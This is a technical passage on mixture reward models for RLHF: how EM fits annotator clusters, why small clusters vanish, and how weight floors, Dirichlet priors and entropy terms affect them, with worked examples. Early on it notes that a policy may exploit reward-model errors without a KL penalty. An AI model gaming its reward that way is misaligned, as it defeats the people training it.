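# Keeping small annotator clusters in mixture reward models: weight floors, reweighting, stability selection and max-min objectives

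## What is an annotator cluster, and how is a mixture of reward models fitted?

A mixture reward model is a statistical model of human preferences that contains several reward functions, each describing one cluster of annotators, the people who label AI answers. Developers of language models ask annotators which of two answers they prefer and use the replies to steer what the language model writes. The usual method fits one reward function to everybody, while a mixture allows for annotators who want different things, such as short answers or a cheerful tone. Small clusters tend to vanish during the fitting. Researchers have tried to keep them by setting minimum weights or sizes, counting underrepresented annotators more heavily, retaining the clusters that reappear when they resample the data, and training the final model for whichever cluster it serves worst.

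### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reward models are fitted as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The dataset records only this preference, with no score for either answer. To get scores, we use a reward function, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$ that should be higher for answers people like better.

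The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the verdicts. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It makes the probability of preferring one answer to another depend on their difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

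Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 0.85 gives about 0.7. Adding five points to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards. Under this formula, no reward function can reproduce circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

To fit the reward function, developers look for the one that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. With $y^w$ for the preferred answer and $y^l$ for the other, they maximize the log-likelihood

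$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big).$$

In practice $r$ is a language model. Developers replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, then train the whole network on the comparisons.

The finished reward model then stands in for the annotators. The language model, or policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is

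$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved away from it. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model instead of writing better answers.

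Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same mathematics without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the reward and maximizes the Bradley-Terry likelihood directly over the policy.

### One reward function for people who disagree

In an invented population of 200 annotators, 10 form a minority. Each annotator labels 10 comparisons. On every comparison, a minority annotator picks the first answer with probability 0.7, and a majority annotator picks it with probability 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer's reward minus the second's is therefore about 0.85 for the minority and −0.85 for the majority.

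A single reward function gives one probability per comparison, whoever is answering. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. For the invented population, that is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.32, which is close to the majority's 0.3 but on the wrong side of one half for the minority, whose probability is 0.7.

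Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model keeps an irreducible error when subpopulations differ, however flexible its reward function. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings learns an average that may not resemble any actual person. For example, in a simulation in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), four different reward functions generated the preferences, and standard RLHF blended them into one.

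A *group* is a set of people who share preferences, whether or not any model detects them. A *cluster* is a set of annotators that a fitted model puts together. The 10 minority annotators are a group by construction, but whether they end up as a cluster depends on the data and the fitting method. A model can also return a spurious cluster, which matches no group.

No one has a list of the groups that real annotators belong to, and sharply separated groups may not exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum and defend discrete types as a standard approximation. A mixture with four reward functions divides such a spectrum into at most four clusters, whose boundaries may be arbitrary.

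### The mixture likelihood, one annotator at a time

Suppose there are $K$ clusters. Cluster $k$ has its own reward function $r_k$ and a mixing weight $\eta_k$, the share of the population that the model assigns to it. The weights add up to one. Write $P_k(a_{ij})$ for the Bradley-Terry probability, under $r_k$, of the $j$-th answer that annotator $i$ gave. The log-likelihood of the whole dataset is then

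$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} P_k(a_{ij}) \right),$$

with $n$ annotators and $m_i$ answers from annotator $i$. It is easiest to read from the inside. The product is the probability of everything annotator $i$ said, supposing that $i$ belongs to cluster $k$. Since nobody knows the cluster, the formula averages over the possibilities, using the mixing weights, and only then takes the logarithm.

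Annotator identifiers matter because the product combines all of one person's answers, so that ten weak hints about that person add up to a fairly strong one. The dataset therefore has to record which answers came from whom. A stable number for each person is enough, without a name or demographic label.

Many preference datasets lack even that, and some methods do without it. Shen and colleagues write the mixture for each comparison separately:

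$$\sum_{i,j} \log \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \, P_k(a_{ij}) \right).$$

In their version, every comparison has its own hidden cluster, and the weights also vary with the prompt. The same person can therefore count as minority on one question and majority on the next. In the invented population, a single choice of the first answer raises the probability that the comparison came from the minority from 0.05 to 0.11, and a single choice of the second lowers it to 0.02. Further answers from the same person can't be used to refine that estimate. No matter how many single comparisons are collected from unknown people, they may not be enough to determine the groups.

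The clusters also mean something different. Shen and colleagues build part of their training data by splitting ratings into separate dimensions of quality and pooling the resulting pairs, so their clusters can correspond to criteria as easily as to people. The same is true of *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses rankings of several answers instead of pairs and assigns each ranking separately to a hidden cluster. A small cluster in such a model is a small share of the comparisons, so protecting it does not necessarily protect any particular set of annotators, though the model may still predict preferences well.

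### Expectation-maximization with soft assignment

The annotator-level likelihood is hard to maximize directly because the best reward functions depend on which annotators belong to each cluster, and the best assignment of annotators depends on the reward functions. Expectation-maximization (EM) therefore alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the cluster parameters fixed and computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each cluster. The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and refits the parameters. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO applies EM to DPO, with the same form of updates but one policy per cluster instead of one reward model.

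*E-step.* For each annotator $i$ and cluster $k$, compute the responsibility, which is the probability, given all of that annotator's answers, that the annotator belongs to the cluster:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{j} P_k(a_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \eta_\ell \prod_{j} P_\ell(a_{ij})}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with the mixing weights as the prior. It assumes, as Chidambaram and colleagues state, that annotators of every type are equally likely to receive any given prompt. If people chose their own prompts, their choices could be evidence about their type, which the formula would ignore.

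Suppose an annotator from the invented population picks the first answer 7 times out of 10, and the model currently has the correct answer probabilities and mixing weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Under the minority's reward function those ten answers have probability $0.7^7 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.00222$, and under the majority's $0.3^7 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.000075$. The answers are about 30 times as probable if the annotator is in the minority. But the majority is 19 times as large, and the two considerations nearly cancel:

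$$\gamma = \frac{0.05 \times 0.00222}{0.05 \times 0.00222 + 0.95 \times 0.000075} \approx 0.61.$$

Counting people gives the same figure. On average, 2.7 of the 10 minority annotators will choose the first answer exactly seven times, and so will 1.7 of the 190 majority annotators, because there are so many of them. Of those 4.4 people, 61% are in the minority.

*M-step, mixing weights.* The new weight of each cluster is its average responsibility:

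$$\eta_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik}.$$

EM-DPO starts with equal weights, which for the invented population would be 0.5 and 0.5. If the answer probabilities were held at their true values and the answers came in exactly the expected proportions, the minority's weight would fall to 0.17 after one round and 0.09 after two, and would settle at 0.05. In a real fit, the answer probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated along with the weights.

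*M-step, weighted refit.* Each cluster gets a new reward function from everybody's comparisons, with each annotator's comparisons weighted by responsibility:

$$r_k^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^w)-r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^l)\big).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model objective with a weight on each comparison. One annotator chose the first answer in seven of ten comparisons, and all ten have weight 0.61 in the minority's refit and 0.39 in the majority's. The E-step then runs again with the new clusters.

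Chidambaram and colleagues warn that EM is sensitive to where it starts. If all the clusters began as identical copies of one model with equal weights, every responsibility would be $1/K$, every cluster would receive the same refit, and the copies would stay identical. They avoid this by using K-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, to make the first assignment. They ran five rounds on a language model with 7 billion parameters, training with one pass through the data, so the M-step only approximated the maximum in the formula. They chose the number of clusters $K$ by comparing results on validation data.

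### Hard assignment, and the missing weights

Chakraborty and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler algorithm, also under the name of EM, as the first stage of a method that then trains the language model for its worst-served cluster. In their E-step each annotator goes wholly to one cluster:

$$k(i) = \arg\max_{k} \prod_{j} P_k(a_{ij}).$$

Their M-step refits each reward function by ordinary maximum likelihood on the annotators assigned to it. The annotator who chose the first answer seven times now contributes all ten comparisons to the minority cluster and none to the majority.

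This algorithm has no mixing weights $\eta_k$. It assigns annotators as if every weight were $1/K$, so a cluster's size has no influence on who joins it next. The following table shows where that matters in the invented population, again with the correct answer probabilities and with head counts given as expected values.

| First-answer choices out of 10 | Minority annotators | Majority annotators | Responsibility of the minority cluster | Hard assignment |
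|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 38.0 | 0.01 | majority |
| 5 | 1.0 | 19.6 | 0.05 | tie |
| 6 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.22 | minority |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.61 | minority |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.89 | minority |

In the row for six choices, about nine people give that pattern of answers, and seven of them belong to the majority. Hard assignment puts all nine in the minority cluster at full weight, while soft assignment gives that cluster a weight of only 0.22 for each person.

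Chidambaram and colleagues claim that their soft updates have better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering, and they classify the algorithm in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) as hard clustering. It is hard to say how much of the theoretical advantage remains after five approximate rounds on a neural network. Hard clustering also has no mixing weights, so it cannot use a weight floor, meaning a lower limit on every $\eta_k$ during fitting. Keeping small clusters under hard assignment requires a constraint on the number of annotators in each cluster instead.

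## Why do small clusters disappear during fitting?

A small group can fail to become a cluster for three reasons. Its members may answer too few questions to outweigh the low prior probability of belonging to it. The fitting may lock in an early mistake or stop before correcting one. Or the developer may choose too few clusters for the group to get its own.

### Too few answers to outweigh the mixing weight

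The E-step is easier to follow in log-odds. With two clusters, Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\gamma_i}{1-\gamma_i} \;=\; \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \;+\; \sum_{j}\ln\frac{P_{\text{min}}(a_{ij})}{P_{\text{maj}}(a_{ij})}.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is annotator $i$'s responsibility for the small cluster, and $\eta$ is that cluster's mixing weight. The first term is the same for every annotator, and the second is the evidence from the annotator's own answers. If their sum is positive, the annotator is more likely to belong to the small cluster.

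In the invented population, everyone's log-odds of belonging to the minority start at ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. Each choice of the first answer adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and each choice of the second subtracts 0.85. A minority annotator chooses the first answer 70% of the time, so their log-odds rise by 0.34 per comparison on average and take about nine comparisons to reach zero. Each annotator answers ten, so the average minority member ends at 0.44, only slightly above zero.

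Many members fall short of the average. About 3.5 of the 10 choose the first answer six times or fewer, which leaves them with a responsibility below one half. The ten members contribute 5.7 of the small cluster's total responsibility of 10, and the other 4.3 comes from majority annotators who happened to answer like the minority. These figures assume that every parameter of the model is already correct.

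The next table gives the number of comparisons, rounded up, that an average member needs to break even. The columns show how often minority and majority annotators choose the first answer.

| Minority's share of the population | 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.7 against 0.3 | 0.6 against 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 9 | 37 |
| 1% | 3 | 14 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 21 | 86 |

A group fifty times smaller needs only a little over twice as many answers per person, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the group's share. How sharply the groups disagree matters much more. In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues gave every simulated user 32 questions, and the smallest group made up 15% of users, so their method faced a fairly mild version of the problem.

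### How an early loss can become permanent

When a cluster loses members in the E-step, its weight falls in the M-step, which makes annotators less likely to be assigned to it in the next round. Losing members also changes the cluster's reward function, which is now fitted to a different set of annotators.

Suppose EM starts with the correct weight of 0.05 and the correct probability of 0.7 for the minority, but puts the majority's probability of choosing the first answer at 0.4 instead of 0.3. Someone who chose the first answer seven times then looks less unusual for a majority annotator, and the small cluster's responsibility for that person drops from 0.61 to 0.25. The table tracks the small cluster for three rounds, using expected head counts. The hard version of EM used here keeps the mixing weights and assigns each annotator entirely to the more probable cluster.

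| | Soft: weight | Soft: probability of first answer | Hard: weight | Hard: probability of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| Round 1 | 0.028 | 0.72 | 0.021 | 0.84 |
| Round 2 | 0.035 | 0.74 | 0.021 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.038 | 0.74 | 0.021 | 0.84 |

Both versions lose about half the cluster in the first round. Soft assignment then slowly recovers it, because people who chose the first answer seven times still have some weight in the cluster. Their responsibility rises from 0.25 to 0.41 and then 0.49 as the estimate for the majority improves.

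Hard assignment never recovers, because it keeps only the four or so people who chose the first answer at least eight times, so the refitted small cluster describes a more extreme preference than the minority really has. By the second round the majority's probability is back to 0.31, which is nearly right, but the people who chose the first answer seven times still can't return. Their answers are 13 times as probable under the small cluster's reward function, but the majority cluster is 47 times as large. Six of the ten minority annotators therefore stay in the majority cluster permanently. If the same algorithm had started from the correct values, it would have kept everyone who chose the first answer at least seven times.

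Fixing the mixing weights in advance removes only part of this feedback. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fix them in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which clusters users by their good-or-bad ratings of a robot's movements. They warn that a cluster which temporarily has few users can overfit to them and destabilize the next E-step, while fully soft updates can blur the boundaries between clusters. As a compromise, they let a little of every user's data into every cluster.

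### Bad starting points and slow convergence

The previous example started the minority cluster close to its true values, which nobody knows in practice. Suppose EM instead starts with equal weights and two nearly identical clusters, whose probabilities of choosing the first answer are 0.35 and 0.30. After five rounds of soft assignment, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.26 and the weights are 0.49 and 0.51. Both clusters consist mostly of majority annotators, and both predict that their members prefer the second answer. The estimates are still moving in the right direction, but a developer who stopped after five rounds, the number Chidambaram and colleagues ran on their language model, would conclude that no minority prefers the first answer.

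Starting from K-means, as they did, can still miss a small group. When K-means with two clusters is applied to the number of times each annotator chose the first answer, its best solution splits the majority. One cluster contains everyone who chose the first answer at most three times. The other has about 76 people, only 10 of them from the minority. K-means minimizes the sum of squared distances within clusters, and splitting the 190 people in the majority reduces that sum more than separating out the 10 in the minority.

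Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give both clusters an equal start. They study users of an emotional-support service and count a user as minority if at most 60% of that user's ratings are high, which covers 18.6% of conversations. Their two models begin as copies of the same network, and they seed one cluster with 20 majority users and the other with 20 minority users. The smaller cluster then has as much data as the larger one in the first round, but developers need a working definition of the minority before clustering begins.

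Simulations with normal distributions show most clearly how slow EM can be with a small component, because the true answer is known. In *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*, Naim and Gildea (2012) generated data from two overlapping normal distributions with means of −5 and 5, and gave the first a weight of only 0.025. After 100 rounds, EM put that component's mean at −0.497 and its weight at 0.059. The component had survived with more than twice its true weight, but it had spread out and shifted toward the larger one. A cluster's size is therefore weak evidence that it still describes the group it came from.

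EM needed only 12 rounds with equal weights and the same means, and 23 with the weight still tiny but the means moved to −10 and 10. So the slowdown comes from a small weight combined with overlap, and the annotators' answers in the running example overlap a good deal. Naim and Gildea attribute it to the shape of the likelihood surface, which becomes long and flat as one weight shrinks, so each round gains very little. They add that EM usually reaches the true values if it runs for many more rounds, and they speed it up by temporarily making the responsibilities sharper than Bayes' rule would. For a neural reward model, however, each additional round requires more training.

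### When one reward head takes all the data

Many developers replace the full EM procedure with a single network that has several output heads, one per cluster, and train everything by gradient descent. In winner-takes-all training, the loss for an example is the smallest loss of any head:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{k}\; \ell\big(f^{k}(x),\,y\big).$$

Only the winning head receives a gradient, as *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) explains. A head that never wins never learns.

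*Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) describes how a small early lead grows in a related kind of network, where a gate sets how much each sub-network, or expert, contributes. The experts that do best on the first few examples get larger gate weights, so they train more, improve faster and get still larger weights, until they dominate the rest. The remedy was to limit how unevenly the gate could assign examples during training.

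Some training rules also lower the scores of candidates that are behind. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) analyzes systems that decide which expert should handle a case. When two experts are both correct but one starts with a slightly higher score, the rule raises that expert's score and lowers the other's.

Whether this happens to annotator clusters depends on how much the annotators agree. In the invented population it would be unlikely. An untrained head gives every answer a probability of 0.5, which predicts the choices of anyone who picked the first answer at least four times better than a head trained on the majority does. Those annotators would be assigned to the untrained head, and it would start learning from them. But real annotators agree about a great deal, for instance that a fluent answer is better than gibberish. A head that learns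 these shared preferences first may predict even the minority's answers better than an untrained head, in which case the untrained head gets no data from which to learn the minority's distinctive preferences.

The evidence that heads collapse in practice is mixed. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) proposes measuring collapse by counting how often each head wins on validation data, with the worst case being one head that wins every time. It reports no collapse in its own audio experiments and attributes this to varied data and random training order, which it says usually prevent collapse. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trained a mixture with three heads on simulated preferences for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The heads' average responsibilities for their matching styles ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The paper calls this a clear separation, but a model that could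 not distinguish the styles would give 0.33. All three heads survived, but their responsibilities barely indicated which data belonged to which head. Counting wins would also not reveal a lost minority group, because a head can win many examples without winning the minority's.

### Choosing too few clusters

Everything so far assumed that the model has a cluster to spare for the minority. That depends on $K$, which the developer has to choose. Adding a cluster almost always improves the fit to the training data, so statisticians charge for the extra parameters. The most common charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

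$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + p\,\ln N,$$

where $L$ is the maximized likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $N$ the sample size. Lower is better. It approximates the Bayes factor between two models, meaning how much the data favor one over the other, as *Variable Selection for Latent Class Analysis* (2015) explains. In practice, an additional cluster has to raise the log-likelihood by at least $\tfrac12 \ln N$ for every parameter it adds.

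Suppose first that we know which 10 annotators are in the minority. A single reward function predicts a probability of 0.32 for the first answer and has an average log-likelihood of −0.627 per comparison. Two separate reward functions raise the average to −0.611, a total gain of 32 units over 2,000 comparisons. With $N$ = 2,000, the penalty is 3.8 units per parameter, so the gain outweighs the penalty for up to eight extra parameters. One of these is the mixing weight, which leaves seven for the minority's reward function.

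A real mixture model has to infer who the members are, and the uncertainty costs about 24 of the 32 units. That leaves a gain of 8, enough for a reward function with a single parameter. In the invented population one parameter happens to be sufficient, because the minority's preference is the same on every comparison. A reward head with 1,000 parameters would face a charge of 3,800 units. BIC would reject it by a wide margin, although the minority is real by construction. (The approximation behind BIC also assumes many more observations than parameters, so nobody should apply it literally to a large neural network.)

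The result also depends on whether $N$ counts people or comparisons, and there is no settled practice. BIC's logarithm reflects how quickly information about a parameter accumulates with independent observations. The 2,000 comparisons are not independent, since each person made ten of them, and each person provides at most one observation of the mixing weight, which favors $N$ = 200. But every comparison provides information about a reward function, which favors $N$ = 2,000. Neither number is right for the minority's reward function, because only the 100 comparisons from its members provide information about it.

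Outside AI, *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses* (2019) sorts survey respondents into types of belief and sets $N$ to the number of respondents. In its simulations, this reliably found the right number of types, provided the data were rich enough to identify them. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) similarly gives the number of students as its example of $N$. The sample-size-adjusted BIC in *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators* (2020) replaces $N$ with $(N+2)/24$, which makes the penalty much smaller. The largest reward function that each version would accept for the invented population is as follows.

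| Sample size used | Charge per parameter | Parameters allowed if membership is known | Parameters allowed if the model infers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 3.80 | 7 | 1 |
| 200 annotators | 2.65 | 11 | 2 |
| 200 annotators, adjusted to 8.4 | 1.07 | 29 | 6 |

So a minority whose preferences take five parameters to describe would count as a cluster under one convention and as noise under the other two.

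Criteria that ignore likelihood can also merge people who differ widely. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered real annotators by their habits in labeling texts as sexist or not. It used the silhouette score, which is high when annotators lie close to their own cluster and far from the next one. For the Spanish annotators, the score was higher with two clusters (0.465) than with three (0.355), but the two-cluster solution grouped people who labeled 7% of texts as sexist with people who labeled 89%. With three clusters, the average gap between an annotator's rate and their cluster's mean fell from 0.099 to 0.059, and each cluster held at least 17% of the annotators.

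The usual way to choose $K$ for a mixture of language models is to try several values on held-out data. Shen and colleagues leave the choice of $K$ to the developer. Chidambaram and colleagues built their validation data from each of the simulated groups, which a developer who doesn't know the groups couldn't do. In an ordinary validation set, a 5% minority supplies about 5% of the comparisons, so even a large improvement for its members hardly changes the average. Chidambaram and colleagues found no trend in accuracy with $K$. They chose four clusters for both datasets because the reward margins, the gaps in reward between preferred and rejected answers, rose little or not at all beyond that, although one dataset had been generated from only three personalities.

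Merging a small group with others is sometimes better, even for its members. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* describes a trade-off between bias from mixing people with different preferences and variance from fitting each model to less data. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) prove an error bound with the same trade-off in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*. Pooling other users' data reduces the error by supplying more information, but adds a bias that grows with the square root of the number of pooled comparisons from people with different preferences.

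In the invented population, the trade-off favors fitting the minority separately. A probability estimated from the minority's own 100 comparisons would typically be off by about 0.05, while the pooled model is off by 0.38. But a reward function with hundreds of parameters might be so noisy when fitted to 100 comparisons that the majority's reward function would work better for the minority.

### How much data a small component needs

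*The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (2020) shows how precisely EM can estimate a mixing weight in the favorable case where components hardly overlap. With a true weight of $\eta$ and $n$ observations, the error is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{n}}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Divided by the weight itself, this becomes $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$, so the relative error depends on $\eta n$, the expected number of members in the sample. If a group is half as large, it takes twice as many annotators to measure its share equally well.

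If 200 annotators are sampled from a population with a 5% minority, the number of minority members varies by chance by about 3 around the expected 10. Overlap between the clusters' answers adds uncertainty, because the model has to infer who belongs to the minority. Even if it knows the correct answer probabilities, it can estimate the number of minority members only to within about 4 from ten answers per person. With one answer per person, the margin is about 16, which is larger than the group itself, so the data could not rule out that the minority is absent.

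*The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) studies two overlapping normal distributions whose positions are already known. As the distance between the components shrinks, the bound on the error in the weight grows in inverse proportion to that distance, and the number of rounds EM needs grows with its inverse square. Both become infinite as the components merge, and once they have merged, no amount of data can determine the weight. EM's error matches the minimax rate, the best that any method can guarantee in the worst case, so a cleverer algorithm would not substantially improve the guarantee.

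Collecting more answers per person helps assign sampled people to the right cluster, but it doesn't add members of a small group to the sample. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 200 people contains two of its members on average, and 13% of such samples contain none.

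## What do minimum weights, minimum sizes and leaks do?

The ordinary M-step sets each mixing weight to the cluster's average responsibility, so a weight can fall to zero. A weight floor prevents this by keeping every weight at or above a set minimum. Other methods pull the weights toward equality, give a small cluster some of the other annotators' data, or assign it a set number of annotators.

### The M-step under a weight floor

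Write $N_k = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}$ for the expected number of annotators in cluster $k$. The mixing weights affect only one term of the M-step's objective, so the M-step can choose them separately from the reward functions. With a floor $f$, the problem is

$$\max_{\eta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} N_k \ln \eta_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \eta_k = 1, \;\; \eta_k \ge f.$$

Introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the sum and a multiplier $\mu_k \ge 0$ for each floor, where $\mu_k$ is positive only if the weight sits exactly at the floor. Setting the derivative to zero gives $N_k/\eta_k = \lambda - \mu_k$. Every cluster above the floor has $\mu_k = 0$, so these clusters have weights proportional to their expected numbers. If $S$ is the set of clusters at the floor, the solution is

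$$\eta_k = f \;\text{ for } k \in S, \qquad \eta_k = \big(1 - |S| f\big)\,\frac{N_k}{\sum_{\ell \notin S} N_\ell} \;\text{ for } k \notin S.$$

One can compute it by raising the weight of every cluster below the floor to $f$ and rescaling the others to fill the remaining weight. If rescaling pushes another cluster below the floor, the procedure repeats. Suppose three clusters have expected numbers of 2, 10 and 188 out of 200, and the floor is 0.05. The first cluster's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Rescaling then shrinks the second from 0.05 to 0.048, so it has to go back up to 0.05, and the third gets the remaining 0.90. Raising the small weights and then dividing all the weights by their total would break the constraint. With two clusters of weight 0.01 and 0.99, this would give the small one 0.048.

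The floor affects the fitted reward functions only indirectly, in the next round, because the small cluster's larger weight raises its responsibility for every annotator.

### A Dirichlet prior instead of a floor

A gentler option is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of weights that add up to one. Its density is proportional to $\prod_k \eta_k^{\alpha-1}$, and an $\alpha$ above 1 makes very small weights improbable. The most probable weights after seeing the data are

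$$\eta_k = \frac{N_k + \alpha - 1}{n + K(\alpha - 1)}.$$

This is the same as adding $\alpha - 1$ imaginary annotators to every cluster. An $\alpha$ below 1 subtracts annotators instead and pushes small weights toward zero. The table compares one M-step under each rule for 200 annotators and two clusters.

| Expected members of the small cluster | No constraint | Floor of 0.05 | Dirichlet prior, α = 5 |
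|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.163 |

If the minority cluster has shrunk to 2 expected members, the prior restores less than half of the lost weight. Restoring all of it would take an $\alpha$ of about 9.9, which would also inflate the weight of a healthy cluster of 10 members to 0.087, whereas the floor has no effect on a healthy cluster.

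The prior's effect also shrinks as data accumulate. With 2,000 annotators and 20 expected members, the prior with $\alpha = 5$ gives a weight of 0.012, almost the same as with no prior. The floor still gives 0.05, no matter how many annotators there are.

### What a higher weight buys

Raising the mixing weight from 0.01 to a floor of 0.05 adds 1.65 to every annotator's log-odds of belonging to the small cluster. In the invented population, each comparison adds an average of 0.34 to a minority annotator's log-odds, so the floor adds only as much as about five comparisons. Changing one answer from the second option to the first adds 1.69, so with the floor an annotator needs about one fewer first-option answer in ten to join the small cluster.

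The next table shows which annotators the model assigns to the small cluster at different weights if it knows the true reward functions and uses hard assignment. Head counts are expected values, and annotators who chose the first answer in five of the ten comparisons stay with the majority when the weights are equal. The last two columns show how often the annotators assigned to the small cluster chose the first answer in those ten comparisons, and how often they would choose it in new ones.

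| Weight of the small cluster | Minority members captured, of 10 | Majority annotators captured, of 190 | First answer, original comparisons | First answer, new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 brings in 2.7 more minority members and 1.7 more outsiders. Raising it further, to equal weights, brings in another 2.0 members and 7.0 outsiders. Half of the cluster is then majority annotators who happened to choose the first answer more often than usual. This makes the cluster's rate of 0.68 misleadingly close to the minority's true 0.7, and on new comparisons the cluster as a whole would be evenly split.

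The bottom row corresponds to MaxMin-RLHF's hard assignment, which in effect uses equal weights. Repeating the procedure makes the problem worse, because after the first refit, people who chose the first answer five times also join the small cluster. It settles at about 38 people, 29 of them from the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues did not see this problem in their clustering test, which used 60 simulated users split evenly between two groups, so equal weights were correct. The algorithm had sorted every user correctly after four iterations. They also tested uneven ratios, up to 10 to 1, on the same kind of data, but only to show how a single reward model fails the smaller group.

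A floor at the true share also can't always undo an early mistake. In the earlier example, hard assignment permanently excluded the people who chose the first answer seven times from the small cluster, although their answers were 13 times as probable under its reward function as under the majority's. With a floor of 0.05, the majority's weight is still 19 times the small cluster's, which outweighs that factor of 13, so these people remain excluded. Only a floor above about 0.071 would return them to the small cluster. Soft assignment recovered without a floor, but a floor speeds up the recovery. After two rounds, the small cluster's average responsibility is 0.046 with the floor and 0.035 without it.

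### An entropy term that favors equal weights

Shen and colleagues use no explicit floor in MiCRo. Their router, a small neural network, assigns each prompt $x$ a weight $w_k(x)$ for every reward head, and the training loss includes a penalty on uneven weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sum_k w_k(x)\, P_k \;+\; \frac{0.5}{n} \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \sum_k w_k(x) \log w_k(x).$$

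Here $P_k$ is head $k$'s probability for the recorded verdict, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The second term, the negative entropy of the weights, is lowest when all heads have equal weight and is meant to keep one head from dominating.

A coefficient of 0.5 is strong. Suppose two heads already have the correct answer probabilities for the invented population, 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority, and only the weights can change. The best weight for the minority head is 0.05 without the entropy term and 0.39 with it. If the heads can change too, the weights become exactly equal, because the first term depends only on the average prediction and many pairs of heads average to the observed rate of 0.32 at equal weights. The correct pair isn't among them, since a head that predicts 0.7 with half the weight contributes 0.35 by itself. The minority head therefore survives but no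 longer matches the minority's preference.

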